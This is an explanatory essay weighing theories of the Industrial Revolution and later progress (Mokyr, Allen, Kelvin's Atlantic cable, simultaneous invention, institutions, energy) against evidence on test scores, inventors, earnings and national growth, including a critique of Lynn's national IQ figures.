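Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, the recipes and drawings people follow to make it work. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen relied mostly on recipes, while philosophers developed theories with little reference to workshop practice. Without theory, people struggled to tell promising projects from hopeless ones and wasted effort on alchemy and perpetual-motion machines.

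That changed when scientists began to insist on precise measurement and repeatable experiments. Research on atmospheric pressure helped engineers improve the steam engine, and knowing how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped them make better steel. A good explanation can also persuade people. In the 19th century the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he couldn't explain why. The Nobel guide suggests that his idea might have had an earlier impact if he could have proved that bacteria caused the deaths.

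Mokyr thinks Britain industrialised first partly because it had many artisans and engineers who could turn a design into a product. People who lose their livelihoods to new machines often try to stop them. In Mokyr's account, Parliament gave rival interests a place to bargain, which made it harder for privileged groups to block whatever threatened them.

### Wages, coal and the spinning jenny

Robert Allen puts more weight on prices in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers with coal and equipment paid for themselves in Britain but not elsewhere. If he is right, even very clever French inventors had little reason to invent such machines.

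One of Allen's main examples is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame on which one person could spin many threads at once. He compared its price with the wages it saved. *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2010) reports his finding that around 1780 a jenny returned 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and minus 5.2% in India. Allen assumed that buyers wanted at least 15%. Developing a machine cost a lot of money, so inventors would do it only where they expected enough buyers.

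Crafts then varied the assumptions. Jennies cost less in England than in France, and at the English price a jenny would have been worth buying even at French wages. If owners had run it for half the day on 300 days a year, instead of 40% of the day on 250, the return in France would have risen to 18%. He also calculated that the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it.

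That last result is the most damaging to Allen's argument. If the incentive existed for a hundred years and nobody acted on it, the invention must have required something besides high wages. That may have been a large enough market or the idea itself. If it was the idea, more inventive people might have invented the jenny much sooner. The high wages are also in dispute. The Hindu summarises a 2018 paper in which Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that British spinners were poorly paid.

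Allen checked Mokyr's account against 79 inventors. About half had links with Enlightenment science, but these were common in steam and rare in textiles and metals, which had a much greater economic impact. Crafts considers this a partial test at best, because Mokyr credits most of the gains to small improvements by craftsmen whose names nobody recorded. Allen also accepts that culture and education may explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in 1800 rather than 1400, so the two accounts are easier to combine than Allen's and Mokyr's criticisms of each other suggest.

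### Encyclopaedia readers and watchmakers

The *Encyclopédie* was the most important collection of scientific and technical knowledge in eighteenth-century France. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of subscriptions to a cheaper edition of 1777–79, which still cost a carpenter about half a year's wages. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) used the list to estimate how many scientifically minded people lived in each city. Of the 193 French cities with population figures for 1750, 85 had subscribers.

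In the working-paper version, Squicciarini and Voigtländer report that cities with subscribers typically grew by about 67% between 1750 and 1850, while those without grew by about 30%. Among cities of similar size, and in some comparisons also near each other, those with subscribers still gained 16% to 28% on the others. From 1700 to 1750, before French industry took off, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Literacy did not predict growth, although places where more men could sign their names tended to be better off. In a survey of more than 14,000 firms in the 1840s, firms in regions with many subscribers were more productive in innovative industries but not in old ones.

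Cities that were already prospering might have bought more encyclopaedias, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer repeated the analysis with scientific societies founded before 1750 and found the same pattern. The number of noble families in a city, a rough measure of its wealth, did not predict growth unless subscribers lived there too.

Still, subscribing to an encyclopaedia is better evidence of education and curiosity than of reasoning ability. The history of the Huguenots, the French Protestant minority, may explain some of the pattern. The state restricted their employment and barred them from public office, so ambitious Huguenots went into trade and industry. Successful Catholic merchants, by contrast, often left business for a government post or a noble marriage. Equally able people could therefore contribute very different amounts to industry.

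In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared the 41 counties of England to see why some industrialised and others did not. They found that industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skill was high, and that literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little. To measure skill in the 1790s, they used the 1851 census to count male mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 and over by county of birth. Most of these men would have been apprentices in the late 1790s.

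In the 2020 draft, skill, 1760s wages and market access together accounted for 70% of the variation between counties in the share of men working in textiles in 1831. A county with 1% more skilled men had about 2% more of its men in textiles, and one with 1% higher wages had about 6% fewer. Because mills might have attracted mechanics rather than mechanics attracting mills, Kelly and colleagues also used the cost of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century as a stand-in for local skill, and the results barely changed.

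The finding on wages fits poorly with Allen's argument about why Britain differed from France, but a comparison of English counties can't refute it. Kelly and colleagues also object, more directly, that French labourers were no cheaper than English ones for the same output, because the English produced more.

Coal also mattered in their account, mostly as a source of heat. In 1800 water wheels supplied about 70% of British industrial power and coal only about 20%. But smiths, founders and glassmakers had burned coal in their furnaces for centuries, and the trades that grew up around coal trained the people who later built machines.

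James Watt's steam engine shows how much invention depended on skilled metalworkers. Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. He made little progress until 1774, when he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham and could get precise cylinders from the ironmaster John Wilkinson. Watt had been just as clever in Scotland, but he had lacked well-made parts. Boulton's money must have helped as well.

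So a small minority seems to have mattered a great deal, as people who attribute progress to individual intelligence would expect. But its members had learned most of their skills from masters, who had learned from earlier masters. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), a study of the wrights who built machinery, traces their training back to the medieval economy.

### What institutions change

Many economists credit institutions such as secure property rights, patents and representative government for material progress. The other half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose mathematical model shows one way institutions could matter. In the model, a firm invents a better product, patents it and earns high profits until a rival invents a better one. Firms spend more on research when they expect to stay ahead for longer, so the same researchers can produce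 fast or slow growth depending on the institutions they work under.

In France, subscriptions predicted city growth both before and after 1800, despite the upheaval of the Revolution, so local institutions are unlikely to explain the pattern. But France was highly centralised and its cities lived under much the same rules, so a study of France alone can't show how much Britain owed to Parliament, or to having weak guilds, which let apprentices move into new trades more freely.

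### A cable across the Atlantic

In 1856 the American businessman Cyrus Field and his British partners founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company to connect Ireland with Newfoundland, which took them ten years.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1857 | The cable snapped a few hundred miles out |
| 1858 | Two ships completed the line in August, but it went dead within weeks |
| 1865 | The cable broke after about two-thirds of it had gone down |
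| 1866 | A new cable reached Newfoundland in July and kept working |

A submarine cable consists of a copper core surrounded by insulation, with seawater outside. The core and the water store electric charge on either side of the insulation, so a current has to charge the cable as it travels, and a sharp pulse at one end arrives at the other as a slow swell. In 1855 the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published a theory of this effect. The voltage v at distance x and time t follows the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar:

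∂²v/∂x² = rc · ∂v/∂t,

where r is the resistance of each mile of cable and c is its capacitance, the charge that each mile stores per volt. It follows that the delay is proportional to r × c × length². A cable of 2,000 miles is 80 times as long as one of 25 miles across the English Channel, so if the two are otherwise identical, its delay is 6,400 times as long. Doubling the width of both the core and the insulation leaves c unchanged and cuts r to a quarter, so signals can go four times as fast. Raising the voltage makes each pulse bigger but no shorter.

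The company's electrician, a surgeon named Wildman Whitehouse, rejected the rule about length, and the company made the 1858 cable with a thin core. Thomson contributed a very sensitive detector, in which a tiny magnet turned a mirror and moved a spot of light. Even so, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took about 16 hours to transmit. Whitehouse tried to force signals along the line with around 2,000 volts, which probably made the cable fail sooner, but the insulation was badly made and might well have failed anyway.

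Engineers relied mainly on what they learned from failures to fix bad insulation and stop cables from snapping, problems that a theory of signal speed could not solve. A British inquiry reported in 1861 that only about 3,000 of the roughly 11,000 miles of submarine cable laid so far were working, and it recommended better manufacture and testing. For the next attempts, the builders used stronger armour and better machinery for letting out the cable. They also had the *Great Eastern*, the only ship large enough to carry the whole length. Its owners had built it for long passenger voyages, but it lost money on them. After three failures, investors put up another £600,000 for the 1866 attempt.

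Thomson's theory influenced the new design. The core had nearly three times as much copper per mile and heavier insulation, which by his formula should cut the delay by more than half. He had also shown that commercial copper varied widely in conductivity, so the makers tested it. The 1866 cable carried about eight words a minute, some 80 times the speed of the Queen's message. The thicker core accounts for only a small part of that improvement. Much of the rest presumably came from sound insulation, purer copper and better operating methods.

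Causal understanding is more useful when trials are expensive. The students in Lille improved their wheels by trial and error, and could try another wheel within minutes. Engineers might eventually have discovered the same way that thick cores work better, but each attempt to lay a cable across the Atlantic cost a fortune. Although Thomson had published the right equation three years before the 1858 cable failed, it had little effect on that cable's design, which other people controlled.

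### Ledgers, presses and packets

The earliest known writing comes from Uruk, in what is now Iraq, where officials pressed signs into clay about 5,300 years ago. Most of the early tablets are accounts of goods and work, such as grain, beer, livestock and labour, and literature appeared only centuries later. An official with a ledger could keep track of far more debts than anyone could remember. But DeLong (2025), in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, thinks writing made little difference for its first several thousand years, before its slow spread helped science and industry begin to grow rapidly. Few people could read, and scribes had to copy every text by hand.

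Printing made copies cheap. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with those that did not. The cities with presses had no advantage beforehand, but their populations grew by about 21 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600, when the average city grew by 30%. Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg set up his press, to predict which cities got one early, and again found a large effect. But Squicciarini and Voigtländer found no sign that early presses helped French cities between 1750 and 1850, by which time books travelled widely.

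The internet depends on packet switching, in which the sender's computer cuts a message into short blocks, each labelled with its destination. Machines along the way store each block briefly and pass it on by whatever route is free, and the receiving computer puts the blocks back in order. A traditional telephone call, by contrast, reserved a line from end to end, even while nobody spoke.

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation in California, developed packet switching in the early 1960s because he wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory arrived at the same idea in 1965, before he knew of Baran's work, because he wanted many people to be able to share a computer without tying up telephone lines. Both divided messages into blocks of 1,024 bits. Neither got the national network he proposed. The US Defense Department's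 research agency paid for the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, which began running in 1969.

### Inventing the same thing twice

Baran and Davies are one of many such pairs. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They suggested that once a society has both boats and steam engines, somebody is bound to build a steamboat.

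The sociologist Robert Merton later worked with Elinor Barber to study 264 cases in which more than one scientist had independently made the same discovery. Two scientists had made the discovery in 179 of these cases, and three had in 51. Merton and Barber also went through some 400 of William Thomson's papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that Thomson acknowledged others had also made. Merton concluded that geniuses are real but replaceable, because a genius alone makes many discoveries that a large number of lesser scientists would otherwise make between them.

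But duplicates don't prove that a discovery was inevitable. If 1,000 discoveries are within reach of one generation, with an average of one discoverer each, and chance alone decides who finds what, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k discoverers as e^(−1)/k!. About 368 of the discoveries then have no discoverer, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that these figures are close to Merton's counts of pairs and triplets.

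In this model, more than a third of possible discoveries have to wait for a later generation. If people were able or numerous enough to raise the average to two discoverers per discovery, only about 14% would have to wait. So frequent duplication is compatible with large gains from greater intelligence. The match with Merton's counts is only suggestive, because historians miss some duplicates and have to decide when two ideas are the same. Baran and Davies, for example, were solving different problems.

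Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that invention doesn't depend on any one genius. They don't show that ordinary ability is enough, because nearly everyone on the lists of simultaneous inventors had unusual talent or training. The links between test scores and invention are better evidence on whether ordinary ability is enough.

### Prices, files and votes

Some of the most important changes since 1700 were in how people coordinate. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that markets, bureaucracies and democracies process information on a scale no individual could. They build on Herbert Simon's argument that people lack the brainpower to find the best solution to a complicated problem, so they settle for one that is good enough and create institutions to help.

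In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, even though hardly any of them know what happened. Statistics and elections similarly reduce millions of facts or opinions to something people can act on.

All these summaries leave things out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. But grain elevator owners could mix good wheat with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. In Maoist China, inflated harvest figures led the government to take too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved.

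Farrell and Shalizi give examples rather than measurements, so their essay does not show how much of modern growth came from better coordination. It does identify an advantage that a comparison of individual minds would miss, since a factory owner with access to a grain market and a census can plan better than an equally intelligent person without them.

These institutions also depend on the people in them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Shalizi and two co-authors write that such technologies would have no effect without individuals who can learn about the world, form new goals and innovate. A manufacturer can learn from the price of tin that it is scarce, but somebody still has to think of a substitute.

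Institutions are therefore a rival explanation to individual intelligence for why one society outproduced another with equally able people. But under Legg and Hutter's broad definition, a market also has some intelligence, so intelligence in this wider sense could explain the effects of institutions too. DeLong takes this idea furthest, arguing that humanity as a whole is already a superintelligence.

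### Control of energy

The biologist Roland Ennos thinks all such accounts overstate the role of intelligence. In Next Big Idea Club's *How Energy Built Civilization, and Could Destroy It*, he argues that humans dominate because they can control and amplify physical power. Upright posture let early humans swing and throw with the force of their whole bodies. Cereal farmers later harnessed animals, water and wind, the Dutch burned peat, and the English burned coal.

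Energy sets limits that intelligence alone can't remove. Smelting iron and powering a steamship both take fuel, however well people understand furnaces and engines. But coal alone does not explain why industry began when and where it did. Coal had lain under Britain, Belgium and China for millions of years, and English cotton spinners had mechanised before they relied much on steam. Coal overtook water as a source of industrial power only around 1830, so it better explains how industrial growth continued than how it began.

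Ennos also describes many inventions, from spears to hydraulic presses, and credits English patents with speeding up innovation. His emphasis on physical power is most useful as a correction to the idea that understanding is enough. Energy and understanding also make each other more valuable. Watt's best-known improvement to the steam engine, a separate chamber for condensing the steam, cut its coal use by more than half. This saved fuel at every pump in Britain that used it, but would have been worth very little in a country without mines to drain.

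## Statistics on test scores, inventors and national income

James Watt never took a reasoning test, so we don't know how much more able he was than other instrument makers. In the twentieth century, armies and schools began to test whole generations, and researchers can now match those scores with patents, degrees and tax records. This lets them compare people of different ability who had much the same tools, laws and libraries.

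### Gifted children, forty years later

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has followed talented Americans since the early 1970s. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five groups with more than 5,000 members in total. Most joined after taking the SAT, a university entrance test, before age 13. Members of the first groups had scored in the top 1% for their age in mathematics.

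Four decades later, about 1,650 people from two of the 1970s groups had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and received 681 patents. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was one of the children, quotes these totals in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. That is 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents per person, but these averages hide how unequal the members' careers were. Only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, and professors write far more articles than most people.

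Even within this select group, higher scores went with more achievement. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) tracked 1,975 children from the top 1% for 20 years. Those in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. Among SMPY members with scores that only one child in 10,000 reaches, 44% earned doctorates, compared with about 2% of the general population, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) found similar results among 259 equally gifted children from a separate talent search at Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

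This is good evidence against the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some modest threshold. It is weaker evidence of how much ability alone achieves. Parents who enter a twelve-year-old for a university entrance test probably help in other ways too, and a high score can get a child into advanced courses. Comparing children within the top 1% reduces this problem, because they were all found through the same kind of search, but those with higher scores may still have received more encouragement.

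A comparison across generations shows how much educational achievement depends on opportunity. The psychologist Lewis Terman began following children from the top 1% around 1920, and 27% of the boys and 4% of the girls eventually earned doctorates. In SMPY's first two groups, the figures were 28% and 24%. Both studies chose girls from the top 1%. The main changes between them were in what universities and employers allowed women to do and in what women expected of themselves.

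Among very able people, other traits help determine who gets furthest. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed 714 graduate students from leading American science and engineering departments for 25 years. Those who became leaders in their fields differed from the rest in their interests, values, personality and how many hours they were willing to work.

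### Who becomes an inventor in Finland

SMPY has no ordinary children to compare with its gifted ones, but Finland has records on nearly everyone. The economist Philippe Aghion and three co-authors linked census records, patents and scores from the tests that the Finnish army gives its conscripts. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) defines an inventor as anyone with at least one patent from the European Patent Office. By that definition, 9,844 of 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981 were inventors.

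Their IQ measure is a test of visual reasoning similar to Raven's matrices, and it covers most men from the 1982 intake onward. Men with the highest possible score were many times more likely to become inventors than those below the median (about 7% compared with less than 1%), but most top scorers never patented anything.

The share of variation attributed to IQ depends on which other factors the model includes. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes a version of the study in which IQ accounted for 66% of the variation the model could explain in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16%. IQ mattered much less for becoming a doctor or a lawyer, where parents' education was the main factor. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft of the study, also included each person's own education, which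 accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, compared with only 16.8% for IQ.

The two results need not conflict. Bright people tend to study for longer, and people who study science or engineering for longer are more likely to invent. A model that leaves out education attributes both effects to IQ, while a model that includes it attributes to IQ only the difference it makes among people with the same degree. Both percentages are shares of the variation the model explains, which is a small part of the total because invention is rare and hard to predict.

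Parents also affect who becomes an inventor. Children of the richest Finns were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the poorest, much as in the United States, even though Finnish universities are free and incomes are fairly equal. Most of this gap disappeared when Aghion and colleagues compared people whose parents had similar education. To test whether parents' education was a cause of the gap, the researchers used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when that parent was 19. Parents who grew up near a university were more likely to get a master's degree, for reasons that had little to do with talent, and their children were considerably more likely to invent.

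The effect shrank after Finland replaced separate academic and vocational schools with a common school in the 1970s. Before then, the country had evidently been losing potential inventors whose only disadvantage was the family or town they came from.

### How able are the highest earners?

Income is a poor measure of what someone contributes to material progress, since a speculator may earn more than the inventor of a vaccine. But nearly everyone has an income, so studies that use it can be much larger.

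Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the conscription test scores of 59,387 Swedish men with their wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Higher-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or about 115 on an IQ scale. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

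Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family advantages and luck. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model behind this idea, in which early success makes later success more likely. Suppose 5% of 1,000 moderately able people and 20% of 50 exceptional people reach the top. That makes 50 moderately able people and 10 exceptional ones. Although an exceptional person is four times as likely to succeed, five out of six successful people are only moderately able.

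The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland and did not find it. His preliminary paper, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), used data on 336,000 men with earnings for the same 11 years of life. The Finnish and Swedish results looked very similar up to the top tenth of earners. Beyond that, average ability in Finland rose more steeply with earnings. Terviö then studied Finland and Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and the slope was steepest at the top in both countries.

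Terviö could not explain the difference. One of his guesses is that the countries separate earnings from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) lend this some support in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, where they found that ability predicts Swedes' capital income much better than their labour earnings. A study that counts only wages could therefore miss some of the most able rich people. Until someone finds the cause, the plateau seems specific to Swedish wages, and larger samples from two neighbouring countries suggest no such plateau.

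Even if the plateau is real, it describes how able high earners are, not how much earnings rise with ability, so it does not show that extra ability brings no reward. In Terviö's data, average earnings rose all the way along the scale of test scores, and somewhat faster near the top. They rose in much the same way with scores on a personality test that covered traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead, so it would be a mistake to attribute the pattern to reasoning alone.

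### Equal scores in rich and poor countries

The people in the Nordic studies all grew up in rich, well-run countries. To see how much difference the country makes, we would need to compare equally able teenagers from all over the world. The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to allowing that. Each country sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They all attempt the same six new problems, each worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

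In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. They looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, what each person had published by 2015 and how often others had cited that work. They use "talent" to mean a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether it comes from birth, practice or both.

Within this tiny elite, higher scores predicted more successful careers. Each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the most informative. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. That ratio is based on very few winners, roughly nine people or about 0.2% of the contestants.

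Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants with equal scores. Relative to those from high-income countries, contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and only about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. They produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Contestants from middle-income countries fell in between. (These percentages are slightly too high, because Agarwal and Gaule read them directly from coefficients on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient of −0.337 is a drop of about 29%, and the 56% should be closer to 43%.)

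If one extra point goes with 2.6% more publications, then coming from a low-income country reduced a contestant's publications by about as much as scoring 13 points lower. The standard deviation of the scores was 11, so even among some of the best young mathematicians in the world, coming from a poor country was a bigger handicap than scoring one standard deviation lower.

Other explanations are possible:

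- Contestants from poor countries may have trained harder for the contest, so that the same score reflects less ability. But rich countries generally have better coaching and training camps.
- They may have cared less about mathematics and used the contest to get into a good university.
- They may have taken their talent elsewhere. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for what 2,272 medallists were doing. Those from poorer countries were no more likely to hold academic jobs outside mathematics or visible jobs in industry, but a search like that can miss a successful local business.

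All of these are hard to rule out completely, but weak universities and the need to earn money are the most natural explanation, and they fit the Finnish records on family background.

Agarwal and Gaule also calculated how much was lost. They multiplied each group's share of the contestants by its shortfall in publications:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.097.

The three terms stand for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. If contestants from these countries had published and been cited at the same rates as those from rich countries, all contestants together would have had about 10% more publications and 17% more citations. More than half of the lost publications come from the middle-income countries, which had a smaller shortfall per contestant but more contestants.

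These estimates leave out anyone whose talent nobody noticed. A girl who leaves school at 11 never enters an olympiad, so Agarwal and Gaule regard their results as a lower bound on the disadvantage of being born in a poor country. They also report that rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because India is allowed to send no more contestants than Luxembourg.

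On the other hand, some of the extra papers might not have added to what humanity knows. Someone else would have come up with some of the theorems, as the long lists of simultaneous inventions suggest, and new mathematicians compete for a limited number of posts. When Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991, they displaced some Americans. Agarwal and Gaule reply that the most talented contribute disproportionately to breakthroughs, so other mathematicians could not easily replace them.

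In the olympiad study, talent and opportunity both play a large role. In the earlier example, output was skill multiplied by stored knowledge. The contestants' careers suggest a third factor, which is access to the people and institutions that hold that knowledge. Skill achieves much less when access is poor.

### Do countries with higher scores grow faster?

If able individuals invent more and earn more, countries with more of them might grow faster. Economists test this with a growth regression, an equation they fit to data from many countries:

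growth = a + b × average test score + c × starting income + other factors.

The number b is how much faster a country tends to grow for each extra point, compared with otherwise similar countries. The number c is usually negative because poor countries can grow quickly by copying technology that rich ones already have.

In *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth* (2006), Garett Jones and W. Joel Schneider ran 1,330 regressions of economic growth on national average IQ and different combinations of other factors. IQ was statistically significant in 99.8% of them. One extra point of average IQ was associated with about 0.11 percentage points more growth a year.

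Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, compared pupils' scores on international mathematics and science tests with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. A lead of one standard deviation in scores was associated with about two percentage points of extra growth a year. Starting income and years of schooling explained about a quarter of the differences in growth between countries. Adding test scores raised this to about three-quarters, and years of schooling no longer predicted growth, which suggests that what pupils learned mattered more than how long they spent in school.

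These national effects are much larger than any found in data on individuals. Jones and Schneider estimate that 15 extra IQ points would add 1.65 percentage points to a country's annual growth. If the boost lasted 40 years, national income would end up nearly twice what it would otherwise have been. For individuals, *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* lists estimates of roughly 1% to 2.4% higher earnings per IQ point, so 15 points would raise one person's earnings by 16% to 42%. In the studies that separated the direct effect of IQ from its effect through schooling, 41% to 72% of the gain in earnings came through longer schooling.

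Jones thinks that countries gain more than individuals from higher test scores because able people make those around them more productive, and perhaps cooperate better. Test scores may instead reflect the effects of factors omitted from the regressions, such as honest officials or good public health, that raise both growth and scores. Running 1,330 regressions does not rule this out if they all omit the same factor.

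Progress also raises scores directly. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies covering more than 600,000 people and concluded that each additional year of education adds one to five IQ points. Many of the studies used changes in school-leaving laws or birthday cut-offs for starting school. After the United States began adding iodine to salt in the 1920s, scores rose by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population, according to James Feyrer and two co-authors (2017). A country that gets rich can afford schools, iodised salt and clean water, so its scores will rise whether or not higher scores made it rich.

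Hanushek and Woessmann partly answer this by comparing immigrants in the United States. The test scores of the immigrants' home country predicted the earnings of those who had gone to school there, but not of those from the same country who had gone to American schools. So the scores seem to reflect something that schools teach and employers pay for. This makes the result more credible as evidence about skills, but less useful as evidence about individual intelligence if intelligence is defined to exclude stored knowledge.

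However, many of the school tests took place near the end of the period of growth that their scores were supposed to explain. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) compared scores with growth in the years after the tests and found a much weaker relationship.

### The trouble with national IQ figures

Another weakness of Jones and Schneider's results is the source of their national averages, *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Lynn and Vanhanen, who believed that differences between countries were partly genetic, had test results for 81 countries and estimated 104 others by averaging the scores of neighbouring countries. El Salvador's 84, for instance, is the rounded average of Guatemala's 79 and Colombia's 88. For Equatorial Guinea, they used the scores of children in a Spanish institution for the developmentally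 disabled.

Later editions have similar faults. Rebecca Sear (2022), who studies human populations and evolution, reviewed the data in *"National IQ" Datasets Do Not Provide Accurate, Unbiased or Comparable Measures of Cognitive Ability Worldwide*. Many samples were small and unrepresentative. Angola's average came from 19 people, and Eritrea's from children in orphanages. Most of the tests were written for people in rich countries, and someone who has never filled in a multiple-choice form may do badly on one even if they reason well.

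The choice of samples can greatly change the estimated average IQ. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average in sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues (2010) reviewed the available studies more systematically and found an average of about 82 by British norms, though they doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Britain. In Jones and Schneider's equation, a 12-point difference corresponds to 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, which is more than many countries have achieved.

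In 2020 *Psychological Science* retracted a paper on religion and violent crime that used the data, at its authors' request. That year the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use the data. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that the publisher Elsevier was reviewing Lynn's papers in its journals.

The IQ figures correlate strongly with international school tests, so they can't be pure noise, as their defenders point out. But errors that consistently lower the scores of poor countries would produce the same correlation. And if school tests are reliable enough to check the IQ figures against, researchers might as well use the school tests instead.

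Jones and Schneider's growth regressions depend on the Lynn data, as does their later estimate that differences in average IQ, through their effect on individual wages, explain about a sixth of income inequality between countries. The results from Hanushek and Woessmann, SMPY, the Nordic armies and the olympiad do not depend on these data.

### Rising scores

Test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, often by around three IQ points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented large gains in 14 countries in 1987. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on Raven's matrices between 1952 and 1982.

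Test scores have risen enough that testers have to keep adjusting the scoring. The Finnish army sorts recruits into nine bands, each half a standard deviation wide, with an average that should be 5. Terviö reports that men born in 1962 averaged 5.05. The army kept the same boundaries as scores rose, and the average had reached 5.87 when it reset the scale in 1996. That rise is equivalent to about six IQ points within roughly 13 years of births. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* mentions that Norway also had to adjust its scoring. *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits* (Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues, 2017) reports that Finnish scores on the personality traits that predict higher earnings rose at the same time, by a similar amount.

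Genes cannot have changed fast enough to explain the changes in test scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) showed that Norwegian scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell, and that both trends also appeared between older and younger brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the cause must be environmental, such as schooling, health, smaller families or how people spend their days.

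The gains were largest on abstract puzzles like Raven's matrices. Flynn thought modern life had taught people to think in abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a schoolchild today says both are mammals, while a farm boy in 1900 might have said you use dogs to hunt rabbits. His answer would have earned few marks, even though it shows a sound understanding of both animals. If we project the trend back a hundred years and take it literally, the average person then would score about 70 today, close to the threshold for intellectual disability. People of that generation ran railways and laid ocean cables, so the tests must partly measure habits of thought that industrial society spread.

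The Flynn effect also offers a rough check on the growth regressions. By Jones and Schneider's estimate, thirty extra points over a century should have added 3.3 percentage points to annual growth, but income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones could fairly answer that the boost fades as a country gets richer, or that ideas were becoming harder to find at the same time. But a simpler reading is that much of the rise in scores was a result of progress.

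### Outside the human range

The slope from these studies may not hold for much larger differences in score. If 15 more points bring a person 30% more income, we can't infer from that what 1,500 more points would bring.

The IQ scale cannot support this, because it is a ranking. A score of 160 means that about one person in 31,000 does as well or better. A score of 200 would mean one in 76 billion, which is about nine times the number of people alive, and a score of 1,600 has no meaning. SAT and olympiad scores cannot support it either, because both have a maximum.

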